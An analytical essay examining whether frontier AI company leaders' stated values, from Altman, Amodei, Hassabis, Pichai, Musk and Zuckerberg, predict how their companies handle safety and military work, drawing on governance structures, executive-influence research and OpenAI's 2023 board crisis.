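# Do AI company leaders' personal values predict how their companies handle safety and government work?

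## The question, the leaders and what would count as evidence

A small number of companies, known as frontier AI companies, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), xAI and Meta. Their leaders talk about right and wrong more than most executives do. They have signed pledges, written essays and given interviews on the dangers of AI, on weapons and surveillance, and on how far profit should decide what their companies build. Those statements matter to anyone who has to guess what a company will do once a promise becomes expensive to keep, such as a legislator choosing between a binding rule and a voluntary commitment.

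The question is whether leaders' stated values, meaning what they have said or signed about right conduct, improve predictions of how their companies handle safety and work for governments, especially armed forces. Safety here means keeping AI models from doing serious harm through misuse or through behaviour nobody intended. Leaders' private beliefs are a separate matter, and outsiders cannot observe them. Most of the evidence comes from people with something at stake, either companies describing themselves or campaigners against them. A share prospectus is more reliable than most such documents on who holds which votes, because securities law punishes misstatements, but on motives it deserves no more trust than a press release.

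### What the leaders say they stand for

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that released ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported that when the company filed to go public in June 2026, Altman published a long post arguing for broad distribution of AI and against control by a handful of companies or governments.

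Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues in 2021. According to The Indian Express, he has long worried about disinformation, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a 2023 interview he put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, though he has since said that he is not "a doomer". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

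Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and sold it to Google in 2014. The Indian Express reports that he and his co-founders made the sale conditional on no military use of DeepMind's technology and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee its most powerful systems. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, published a set of AI principles in 2018 that ruled out building AI for weapons.

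Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and launched xAI in 2023, a few months after signing an open letter that asked labs to pause training the largest models. He says he wants AI to seek the truth above all. Both he and Hassabis signed a 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 that companies should release their models openly, both for safety and to prevent a concentration of power. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

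### Who can overrule them

A leader's values can shape a company only as far as owners, directors, staff and the state leave him free to act. Management scholars call this freedom managerial discretion, and it differs a good deal among these six men. The table shows the formal position inside each company. The entries for Anthropic come mainly from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, and those for OpenAI from the company's own account.

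| Leader | Company | Who can overrule him | What weakens or removes that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time | Altman sits on both boards, and so do most of the other directors |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | A board on which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the majority; on general shareholder votes, a majority of the seven co-founders through the Class F share | He is one of the seven, and his sister chairs the board |
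| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Pichai, and above him Alphabet's board | Little: he runs one part of a much larger company |
| Sundar Pichai | Google and Alphabet | Alphabet's board, and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose ten-vote shares together carry a majority | Little: he has no comparable block of votes |
| Elon Musk | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Nobody inside the company against his will | He controls most of SpaceX's votes |
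| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Nobody inside the company against his will | His ten-vote shares carry a majority |

At Anthropic, two bodies control different things. The Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders, owns the single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, but no claim on profits. Holders of ordinary Class A shares split the other 49.9%, however many shares they own. Any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders don't reach a majority, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

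The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves; their power comes from choosing directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. On paper, the Trust could elect a board majority willing to remove him.

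It is hard to say how firmly that check would hold in a dispute. Anthropic's employees, other than the co-founders, will hold Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters. The AI newsletter thezvi, after a close reading of the prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust resembles a good-governance body more than an AI safety body. The Trust's chair runs a global health organisation, and in October 2026 the other three trustees were a national security analyst, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist. A sceptical Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, found it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety. The accounts also differ on when the Class F share lapses. Lichtenberg puts it at 90 days after fewer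 than three founders remain, and the Los Angeles Times at about three years. On either reading, the founders can expect to keep their votes for a long time.

The OpenAI Foundation has strong legal powers over the company. Bracy (2026), a member of a coalition critical of OpenAI, writes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special share would preserve the Foundation's control of the board even if it sold its whole 26% stake. The weakness in this arrangement is the overlap between the two boards. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the operating company's board, and OpenAI planned for one of the seven to leave that board within a year. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), another critical source, argued that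 the power to hire and fire directors means nothing if people on both boards put the business first. It also credited the Foundation's safety committee with real authority, including the power to halt the release of a model. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Altman. He returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft (the main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, and two of the three directors who had voted him out resigned, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Because formal power can fail in this way, the table gives an upper limit on what each overseer can do.

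Unlike Musk and Zuckerberg, Hassabis heads only a division of a company. The ethics board he asked for in 2014 no longer exists, and his role doesn't let him bring it back. If leaders' personal values affect what companies do, the effect should be easiest to see at xAI and Meta, where the leader can outvote everyone else. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan, which spreads it among a close-knit group. Voting control protects a leader only from shareholders, though. Meta resisted activist investors on children's safety for years, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter.

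### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that a leader's values "matter" may mean that values predict decisions, that values cause those decisions, or that leaders adopt the values that suit their position. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

The forecasting claim is the most modest. It is that a leader's stated values help predict a decision even after accounting for everything known about the incentives and outside pressure at the time. An observer who already knows how a choice would affect revenue and what the government has threatened must be able to forecast better after reading the leader's essays. This can hold even if the leader believes none of what he wrote, because a public promise makes a reversal embarrassing and attracts employees who will protest if he breaks it.

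If a leader's values cause a company's decisions, then a leader with different values, facing the same customers and officials, would have made the company act differently. Nobody can observe that alternative. Amodei's departure from OpenAI shows how hard this makes it to establish that values were the cause. According to The Indian Express, he and his allies disliked a deal that obliged OpenAI to share its technology with Microsoft, and feared that a drift toward commercial goals would make the technology hard to control. They had also fallen out personally with Altman and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and had unsuccessfully asked the board to remove Altman. Their principles and the lost power struggle could each explain the departure.

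The third claim is that a company's position shapes the values its leaders profess. A company that lags behind its rivals gains from open release, because that undercuts what they charge for. A company that sells to cautious corporate customers gains from a reputation for care. If position fully determined what leaders profess, V would add nothing to a forecast once I was known, and both the forecasting claim and the causal claim would fail. It seems more likely that leaders start with sincere views and then find the convenient parts easier to keep. In that case, stated values forecast well until the leader's position changes, and badly afterwards.

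### Aims, and what a leader would give up for them

Leaders' ultimate aims are a poor way to tell them apart. Nearly all of them say they want AI to benefit everyone, and they may well mean it. But while companies compete for the lead, more computing power, money and influence look useful for almost any aim, so a leader who sincerely wants to cure diseases and one who wants glory have the same reason to ship the next model first.

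During a race, leaders may differ in how willing they are to give up power or money for something else, such as a slower release or a refused contract. Much safety work requires no such sacrifice. Research that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, so even a leader with no scruples would fund it.

Evidence about money should also be considered separately from evidence about power. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, some of them options, which come to roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The pledge would cost him about $16 billion and leave him about $4 billion. If he keeps it, he will make a large financial sacrifice, though perhaps a smaller sacrifice of comfort. He would lose almost no power, because the Class F share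 carries its votes regardless of what the founders own. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and keep his say. The pledge is therefore some evidence of how Amodei weighs wealth, but almost none of how he would act if safety required him to give up control.

### What else could explain a decision

Four explanations compete with personal values, and each leaves a somewhat different trace.

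If commercial incentives determine what a company does, it keeps its principles while they do little harm to its business or help it sell and recruit, and loosens them when a rival pulls ahead or a funding round depends on it. Replacing its leaders would then change nothing. The sums involved make this a serious explanation. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic took in $16.96 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. A company with those bills cannot easily stop selling new models. But Anthropic also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it could afford a short pause better than most companies.

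If government pressure were driving companies' behavior, several would shift at about the same time in the direction officials want, and those with the most at stake would shift furthest, whatever their leaders had said before. A company can have more at stake than the value of any single contract. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the contract was worth up to $200 million, but the department could also forbid its other contractors to use Anthropic's products on government projects. Companies may also adjust before officials press them. Anthropic hired two officials from the Biden administration and later, during the dispute, put a deputy chief of staff from Donald Trump's first term on its board. Large companies routinely make such appointments, so these are little evidence about Amodei himself.

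Staff have leverage because skilled AI researchers are scarce and rivals will hire them at once. In 2018 Google backed away from a military contract after employees protested. Jan Leike, who co-led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. If this explanation is right, reversals follow petitions and resignations, and a leader's concern for a principle fades at about the time employees stop caring about it.

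Finally, if legal structure explains how companies behave, decisions should follow votes and legal duties, and the same leader should behave differently after the structure changes. Both OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says this form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable for doing so, which is the company's stated reason for creating the Trust. Structure is also not wholly separate from leaders' values, since leaders help design it. Altman helped design the arrangement under which OpenAI's board dismissed him. Anthropic's founders approved one that shields both the company's mission and the founders themselves from investors, so their approval does not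 show whether they were idealists or simply liked being in charge.

### Which decisions tell us something

Much of what AI companies do fits every one of these explanations. If a careful release pleases customers, impresses regulators and matches the leader's essays, it doesn't show which explanation is right. Amodei hopes such cases will be common. NDTV's *Anthropic's Shares Soar 34% On Market Debut, Valuation Hits $2 Trillion* reported that he said at the opening of trading that if Anthropic could make the right choices on safety and still succeed as a business, others would be inspired to follow. That would be good for the world, but it wouldn't help us judge him. A useful test needs a decision in which the leader's principles conflict with the company's interests.

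Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose some leaders are principled and will make real sacrifices for the values they profess, while the rest are opportunistic and will not. An observer who knows nothing else gives a particular leader a 50% chance of being principled. This number and those below are invented to show how the reasoning works.

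Take a cheap act first, such as signing a statement of concern. Say that 90% of principled leaders would sign, and 80% of opportunistic ones. The chance that a leader who signs is principled is the share of principled signers among all signers:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%.

Now take a costly act, such as turning down a contract that the company badly wants. Only 60% of principled leaders would go through with it, since principled people also flinch, but no more than 10% of opportunistic leaders would:

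(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86%.

An act that requires a sacrifice, which economists call a costly signal, is far better evidence of principle than an easy act, even though fewer principled leaders perform it. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely principled leaders are than other leaders to perform the act. That ratio is 9 to 8 for the easy act and 6 to 1 for the costly signal. It would take about fifteen easy acts to move the observer as far as one costly signal does, and only if each were independent of the rest, which a run of statements from the same press office is not. If a leader declines to send the costly signal, the probability that the leader is principled falls from 50% to about 31%. That doesn't prove bad faith, because four in ten principled leaders would have declined too.

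Amodei's promise not to bend is weak evidence of his values for now, because an opportunist in his place would have had every reason to say the same on the day of a record share sale. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company's public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. That is weak evidence too, since careful lawyers would include such a warning whatever the founders intended. In thezvi's reading, the same document commits Anthropic to slowing the pace of development only if the whole industry does so. Holding back a finished model while a competitor sold a similar one would be much stronger evidence.

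The 10% chance that an opportunist would refuse is the number most open to dispute. A refusal that looks ruinous may win customers, help with recruitment or please the next administration, and a shrewd opportunist will anticipate that. If that chance is 30% instead, the same refusal raises the observer's estimate only to 67%. A refusal is also weaker evidence when the leader risks the company's money but not their own wealth or voting power.

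## What research on executives in other industries leads us to expect

Management researchers have argued for forty years about how much a company's conduct depends on who runs it. Their results give a starting estimate of how often a leader's values show up in decisions, though they are not enough to determine what Altman or Amodei will do. They also show how hard it is to separate a leader's influence from the company's.

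Most of this work starts from upper echelons theory. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, proposed that top managers' backgrounds partly predict a company's strategy and performance. Bekos and Chari (2026), in *Upper Echelons Theory*, attribute this to limited attention. Chief executives face more information than anyone can absorb, so they look at part of it, take in some of what they see, and interpret that in light of their experience and values. Two executives with the same facts can therefore choose differently. Researchers can rarely measure executives' values directly, so they use substitutes such as age, education and career.

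In 1987 Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein added the theory's main qualification, which is that executives' characteristics matter more when executives have more freedom to act, or "managerial discretion". The evidence that Bekos and Chari review supports this. Chief executives' characteristics affected performance more in the United States than in Japan, where companies give them less freedom, and top managers' characteristics affected changes of strategy more in computing than in natural gas. Frontier AI looks more like computing than natural gas because it is a young industry with founders in charge.

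Their review also suggests that an executive's disposition matters more when he is under heavy demands, because he has less time to analyse and falls back on habit. A race between AI companies could therefore make a leader's decisions depend more on his disposition, even if it also narrows his options. The characteristics of a whole management team tend to predict strategy better than those of the chief executive alone. At Anthropic, where seven co-founders share control, the views they hold in common may be a better guide to the company's strategy than Amodei's essays.

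### Managers who change companies

One way to separate a manager from a company is to watch the same person at two companies. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, did this with American records from 1969 to 1999. They followed slightly more than 500 top managers, each of whom had spent at least three years at each of two companies, in a sample of about 600 companies. For each policy, such as how much a company borrowed, they fitted an equation of this form:

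policy = year + company + circumstances + manager + unexplained remainder

The company term accounts for any lasting difference between companies, and "circumstances" covers things that change, such as size and earnings. The manager term must be the same at both of a manager's employers. If managers were interchangeable, adding the manager term would not improve the fit.

Adding individual managers to the equation improved its fit by more than four percentage points on average, with gains of about 2 points for borrowing and 11 for the number of acquisitions. When a manager's first company borrowed 1% more than the rest of the equation predicted, the second tended to borrow about half a percent more than predicted. Bertrand and Schoar then reran the test as if each manager had arrived at the second company three years early, and the pattern almost vanished. That makes it less likely that the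 companies had already changed course before the manager came.

They did not claim that the managers caused the differences, because companies don't choose managers at random. A board that wants acquisitions can hire someone known for making them. The method also doesn't work for managers who never change companies. Zuckerberg has run Meta since he founded it, so the method can't be used to determine which of Meta's practices come from him.

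### Party donations as a measure of values

Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, came closer to measuring values than studies of management style do. They placed 249 chief executives on a scale from conservative to liberal, based on their political donations in the ten years before they took the job. Companies under liberal chief executives made greater advances in corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary action for the public good beyond what the law requires. The difference was larger when the chief executive had more power.

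Liberal chief executives also kept these programmes going when company performance was poor. In *Left, Right and CSR* (Social Science Space, 2013), Chin and his co-authors called conservatives "fair weather supporters", who did more when they thought the company could spare the money. Of the results in this literature, this comes closest to showing that executives keep to a principle under financial strain. Because the executives made their donations before they took the job, the donations can't have been a way of justifying what the company did later.

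A later study of 751 American chief executives, *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019), also linked liberal leaders to more responsible and less irresponsible conduct. But their effort may depend on who is president. According to the ScienceBlog news report *Disagreeing with U.S. president leads CEOs to invest more in social responsibility*, left-leaning chief executives cut back on social responsibility by an average of 18% when they shared the president's politics. The researchers attributed this to these leaders expecting the government to look after the values they care about. If that is right, a leader can act differently under two administrations even if their values stay the same.

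Di Giuli and Kostovetsky (2014), in *Are red or blue companies more likely to go green*, estimated that Democratic-leaning companies spend $20 million a year more on social responsibility than Republican-leaning ones, or roughly 10% of net income. The draft they circulated in 2012 explains that they calculated this figure from responsibility ratings, without observing budgets. They found that companies with ratings one standard deviation higher had 6.4% higher overheads, and used this to convert the ratings gap between companies at opposite political extremes into dollars. That gap reflected the donations of directors and founders and the voters of the home state, as well as the chief executive's politics.

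The chief executive's own politics made a smaller difference. A company whose leader gave only to Democrats scored 0.154 standard deviations higher than one whose leader gave only to Republicans, which by the same conversion is worth about $7 million a year at an average company. For founders who were no longer chief executive, the estimate was 0.125, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The link between politics and responsibility also varied with company size. It was strongest among mid-sized companies and not statistically significant among the largest fifth. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky suggest that responsible conduct is worthwhile for most large, visible companies whatever their leaders think, and too expensive for most small ones. For companies in between, the costs and benefits are close, so personal preferences "break the tie". Frontier AI companies are very large, but they also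 face many close decisions, where their leaders' preferences could still matter.

### Deaths, retirements and chance

Boards often replace a chief executive because they want different policies, so the new leader can seem to have caused a change the board already wanted. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, addressed this by studying departures that the company had not chosen. Their summary of an earlier version, posted by Small (2011) as *Managers Who Lack Style*, describes 8,615 companies between 1990 and 2007, and departures through death, ill health and, in some tests, ordinary retirement. They found no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, borrowing or profitability after these departures.

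After other departures, Fee and colleagues did find unusually large changes, especially where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Unlike Bertrand and Schoar, they concluded that managers do not carry a style from one employer to the next. If so, leaders may still matter, but mainly because boards pick them for the policies they will bring.

Markus Fitza objected in 2014 that much of the measured effect of chief executives is chance. If companies' results were pure luck, independent from year to year, chief executives observed for five years each would still have different averages. An equation with a separate term for each executive would then appear to explain about a fifth of the variation. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that the real effect is much larger than chance would produce.

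Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) tried to meet both objections in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes*. They studied social responsibility, which a company chooses, instead of profit, which depends partly on luck, and used a measure of fit that penalises extra terms. They also compared each chief executive with the conditions he inherited. If three leaders in a row score 5, 10 and 12, the second leader's effect is 1 point under older methods, which measure his distance from the average of 9. Under their method it is 5 points, his distance from his predecessor. Comparing leaders with their predecessors tends to produce larger estimates.

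Across 1,199 chief executives at 819 American companies, who the chief executive was accounted for 29.8% of the variation in responsibility ratings. Inherited company conditions accounted for 33.8%, and industry and year for about 4% each. For 359 successions that followed a death, illness or natural retirement, the chief executive's share was 26.9%. This only partly answers Fee and colleagues, because the board still chooses the successor even when a death makes the vacancy accidental. Ratings may also drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the leader, and the statistical penalty for extra terms in the model doesn't correct for that. Still, both sets of results can be right if leaders have more influence over voluntary conduct than over borrowing and investment.

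Some safety work at an AI company, such as funding a research team, resembles voluntary spending on social responsibility. Delaying a model that customers are waiting for is closer to an investment decision. The research gives more reason to expect a leader to influence whether the company funds the team than whether it delays the model.

A leader's identity also seems to predict ratings far better than his politics does. A difference of 0.154 standard deviations between the two political extremes can account for at most 0.6% of the variation in ratings (0.154² × 0.25, where 0.25 is the largest possible variance of a measure that runs from 0 to 1), whereas the chief executive's identity accounted for about 30%. The studies cover different companies and years, so the comparison is rough, and donations are a crude measure of values. AI leaders have written about the decisions they face, so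 their words should be more informative than political donations. But much of the difference between chief executives' companies may have nothing to do with the values those executives have expressed in public.

### Does competition for capital leave any room?

Some people who worry about AI safety think that competition for money takes away whatever choice a founder had. Training a frontier model costs so much that only large technology companies and the biggest investors can pay for it. On this view, they will not keep funding a company that might shelve a finished model for reasons unrelated to profit. If the company shelves one anyway, it loses its computing power, and then its researchers leave for a rival with fewer scruples. Eventually every company left at the frontier maximises profit, whatever its founders intended, and safety rules and unusual boards last only until they become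 expensive. People who hold this view often cite the pressure that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023.

A related claim is that leaders go on thinking of themselves as responsible by finding a reason why each profitable step was the responsible one, often that a careless rival would otherwise win. Employees who can't accept these reasons leave. If this is right, a leader's stated values will always seem to fit what the company has just done, but they won't help predict what it does next.

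The argument about capital requires investors who are able and willing to punish restraint, and not every company depends on such investors equally. Google and Meta can fund much of their AI work from advertising profits, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have relied heavily on outside money. Anthropic's founders can outvote its new shareholders, but the company still has to pay its suppliers, and its cash would cover a delay of some months far more easily than one of several years.

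Evidence from other industries suggests that investors punish spending on social responsibility, but slowly. In their draft, Di Giuli and Kostovetsky found that companies which expanded their responsibility programmes later had lower stock returns, fewer institutional owners and worse returns on assets. Yet many companies kept up the spending. Holding back a leading AI model could cost a much larger share of income than those programmes, so investors might be less patient with it.

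Rivals also have to be close behind and ready to sell what the cautious company withholds. If the leading company is far ahead, or a law or an agreement restrains everyone, a company loses less by being cautious. The argument also depends on markets eliminating companies that don't maximise profit. This works best with many competitors and many failures, so it can have little effect among five well-funded companies over a few years.

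Founder control frees a founder from shareholder pressure, but the founder may want to win the AI race more than shareholders do. It therefore makes companies less likely to behave alike, but no more likely to behave well. If companies in similar market positions treat the same risk differently, and the differences match what their leaders said beforehand, then the strict argument that market pressure makes leaders' values irrelevant is wrong.

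Some critics say that the companies maximise power rather than profit. This claim is harder to test, because a refused contract can be read as a bid for power over the customer. If any sacrifice can be reinterpreted this way afterwards, no evidence could count against the claim. To test it fairly, we have to estimate how much a sacrifice will hurt the company before anyone knows the outcome. If a company gives up something that informed observers expect to hurt it badly and still stays at the frontier, that counts against the claim. If it falls behind, that supports the argument about capital, even though the founder has shown that he meant what he said.

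Budgets are a poor test for the same reason. A company can give its safety researchers a lot of computing power and still release every model on schedule. Holding a model back for a month hurts the company more, because a rival may release first. Large safety budgets are therefore compatible with the critics' view, but a long voluntary delay is much harder for them to explain.

Looking at the order of events helps test the claim about self-justification. A leader who says in advance what would change his mind, and changes it when that happens, is applying a principle. If he gives the reason only after the money or the threat appears, suspicion is justified, though he may also have learned something. The most useful statements are those a leader made before his present position gave him a motive to make them. The donations that Chin and colleagues used had this advantage. For the same reason,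 the ban on military use that Hassabis sought in 2014 is better evidence of his values than anything he says while running a division of Google.

### Six leaders and almost no successions

Most methods in this literature depend on changes of leader, and frontier AI companies have had very few. Wernicke and colleagues compare each chief executive with a predecessor, which a founder doesn't have. Pichai took over from Google's founders, but he is only one case. Amodei comes closest to the managers in Bertrand and Schoar's sample, since he held a senior post at OpenAI before Anthropic. But he founded his second company, so we can't treat its policies as those of an existing company he joined.

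The sample is also far too small. A simple comparison would need about 660 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.154 standard deviations, and there are only six leaders here. Differences among them would have to be very large to show up statistically. Even then, the differences might not come from their values, because the leaders differ in many other ways.

Founders also influence their companies by choosing the first employees, who may share their views and later hold them to those views. These studies do not separate the founders' influence from that of the staff. *Red, blue, and purple firms*, a study of Fortune 500 companies, found that employees' political donations also predict advances in social responsibility. The link was stronger where a company depended heavily on skilled people and where the chief executive had served for a long time. Both conditions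 are common in frontier AI. When an AI company acts as its founder said it would, it may be hard to tell whether the founder or the staff insisted on it.

The idea of discretion carries over better, though its measured effect is modest. In Wernicke and colleagues' sample, chief executives accounted for 32.7% of the variation where industries give managers a lot of freedom and 27.0% where they give them little. Inheriting a company with plenty of spare resources made a similar difference. These gaps are too small to justify expecting xAI to simply reflect Musk. The researchers also left out heavily regulated industries, so their estimates are a better guide to safety practices that the law leaves open than to a dispute with a defence ministry.

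The research suggests that AI leaders' stated values should help most in forecasting close decisions and decisions made while the company has money to spare. They should help less where funding or relations with the government are at stake. They may still help a little in those cases, because some liberal chief executives kept their programmes going through bad years.

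## OpenAI's change from non-profit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a charity that promised to ignore profit. Ten years later, its commercial arm was a company whose shareholders could earn unlimited returns. Altman helped lead OpenAI throughout, except for five days in 2023. Funding was at stake in every change of structure, and the research on executives gives the least reason to expect leaders to act on their stated values in such situations.

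### Promises and the cost of computing

In its founding statement of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Musk were its co-chairs. Donors had pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. OpenAI (2024) later reported that it had raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk.

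The founders' emails, which became exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, show less settled views. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a non-profit that would hold the technology for the world and pay its staff as a start-up would. By the summer of 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company and quarrelling over who would control it. That September Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the same email they asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and whether AGI was really his main motive. Musk told them to either do something on their own or keep OpenAI a non-profit. Altman replied that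 he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit.

Sutskever and Brockman had worked with Altman for nearly two years and still could not tell what he wanted. In private notes from late 2017, which became public in Musk's lawsuit, Brockman wrote that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the non-profit if they switched to a for-profit form three months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context. OpenAI created its for-profit company about sixteen months after Brockman wrote them.

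Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Two months later the company published the OpenAI Charter, its fullest statement of principle. In the Charter, OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Keeping this promise would mean giving up most of OpenAI's business. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is to AGI, and it has never publicly invoked the clause.

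Someone who read OpenAI's Charter in 2018 could have predicted much of what the company did later. The Charter said OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources", to stay at the cutting edge and to publish less of its research, and all three happened. But commercial incentives pointed the same way each time, so an observer could have made much the same forecast without the Charter. The clause on ceasing to compete would bring the Charter's principles into conflict with those incentives, but it has not been tested.

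In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control, because it now expected to spend billions on computing and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that cap belonged to the non-profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that if licensing some technology was contrary to the mission, "we won't do it".

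When it announced the capped-profit company, OpenAI said it would focus on developing technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. This plan lasted about a year. OpenAI later said that by 2020 it needed to show investors that its technology could earn revenue, so it built its first product.

### November 2023

In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg conference that nobody should trust one person with this technology, and added, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." The board fired him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, which hindered its ability to do its job. The directors gave no examples, even to the staff.

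Sutskever and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, voted to remove Altman. The three outsiders held no shares in the company, unlike nearly everyone else with an interest in the outcome. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the removal.

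Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no board seat and so no vote on the dismissal. It supplied the computing power OpenAI ran on, and it offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. This made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they could continue much the same work at Microsoft. According to their letter, the board had told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of a charity's duty to humanity, but a collapse would have sent most of the staff to Microsoft, which had no such duty. The board also asked Anthropic about a merger, and Anthropic declined.

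Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in 2024.

The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. The lawyers found that trust between Altman and the old directors had broken down. They also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. According to the lawyers, concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the decision to remove him. Altman then rejoined the board.

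Toner gave a different emphasis in a podcast interview that May. She said that Altman had withheld information for years, that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that he gave them inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. In sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of the memo rested on material from another executive, Mira Murati, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the people concerned. Toner and the lawyers can both be right, because directors need to be able to rely on what the chief executive tells them to oversee safety, even if no particular product alarms them.

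The episode is a poor test of whether Altman would choose safety over profit, although people often cite it as one. It is better evidence of who holds power at OpenAI. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him but did not control the employees or the computing power, and the people who could leave decided the outcome. Money gave them a strong reason to want him back, but so did loyalty and anger that nobody would explain the dismissal, and these motives can't be told apart from a signature on a letter. The board might have won if it had published its evidence on the first day or acted after the share sale.

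Altman's statement about the board predicted little about how he would act. When the directors used the power he had praised and removed him, he negotiated a return in which most of them lost their seats. He could fairly answer that they had given him no chance to reply, and WilmerHale's summary supports him on this.

### The safety team's computing power

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over the four years.

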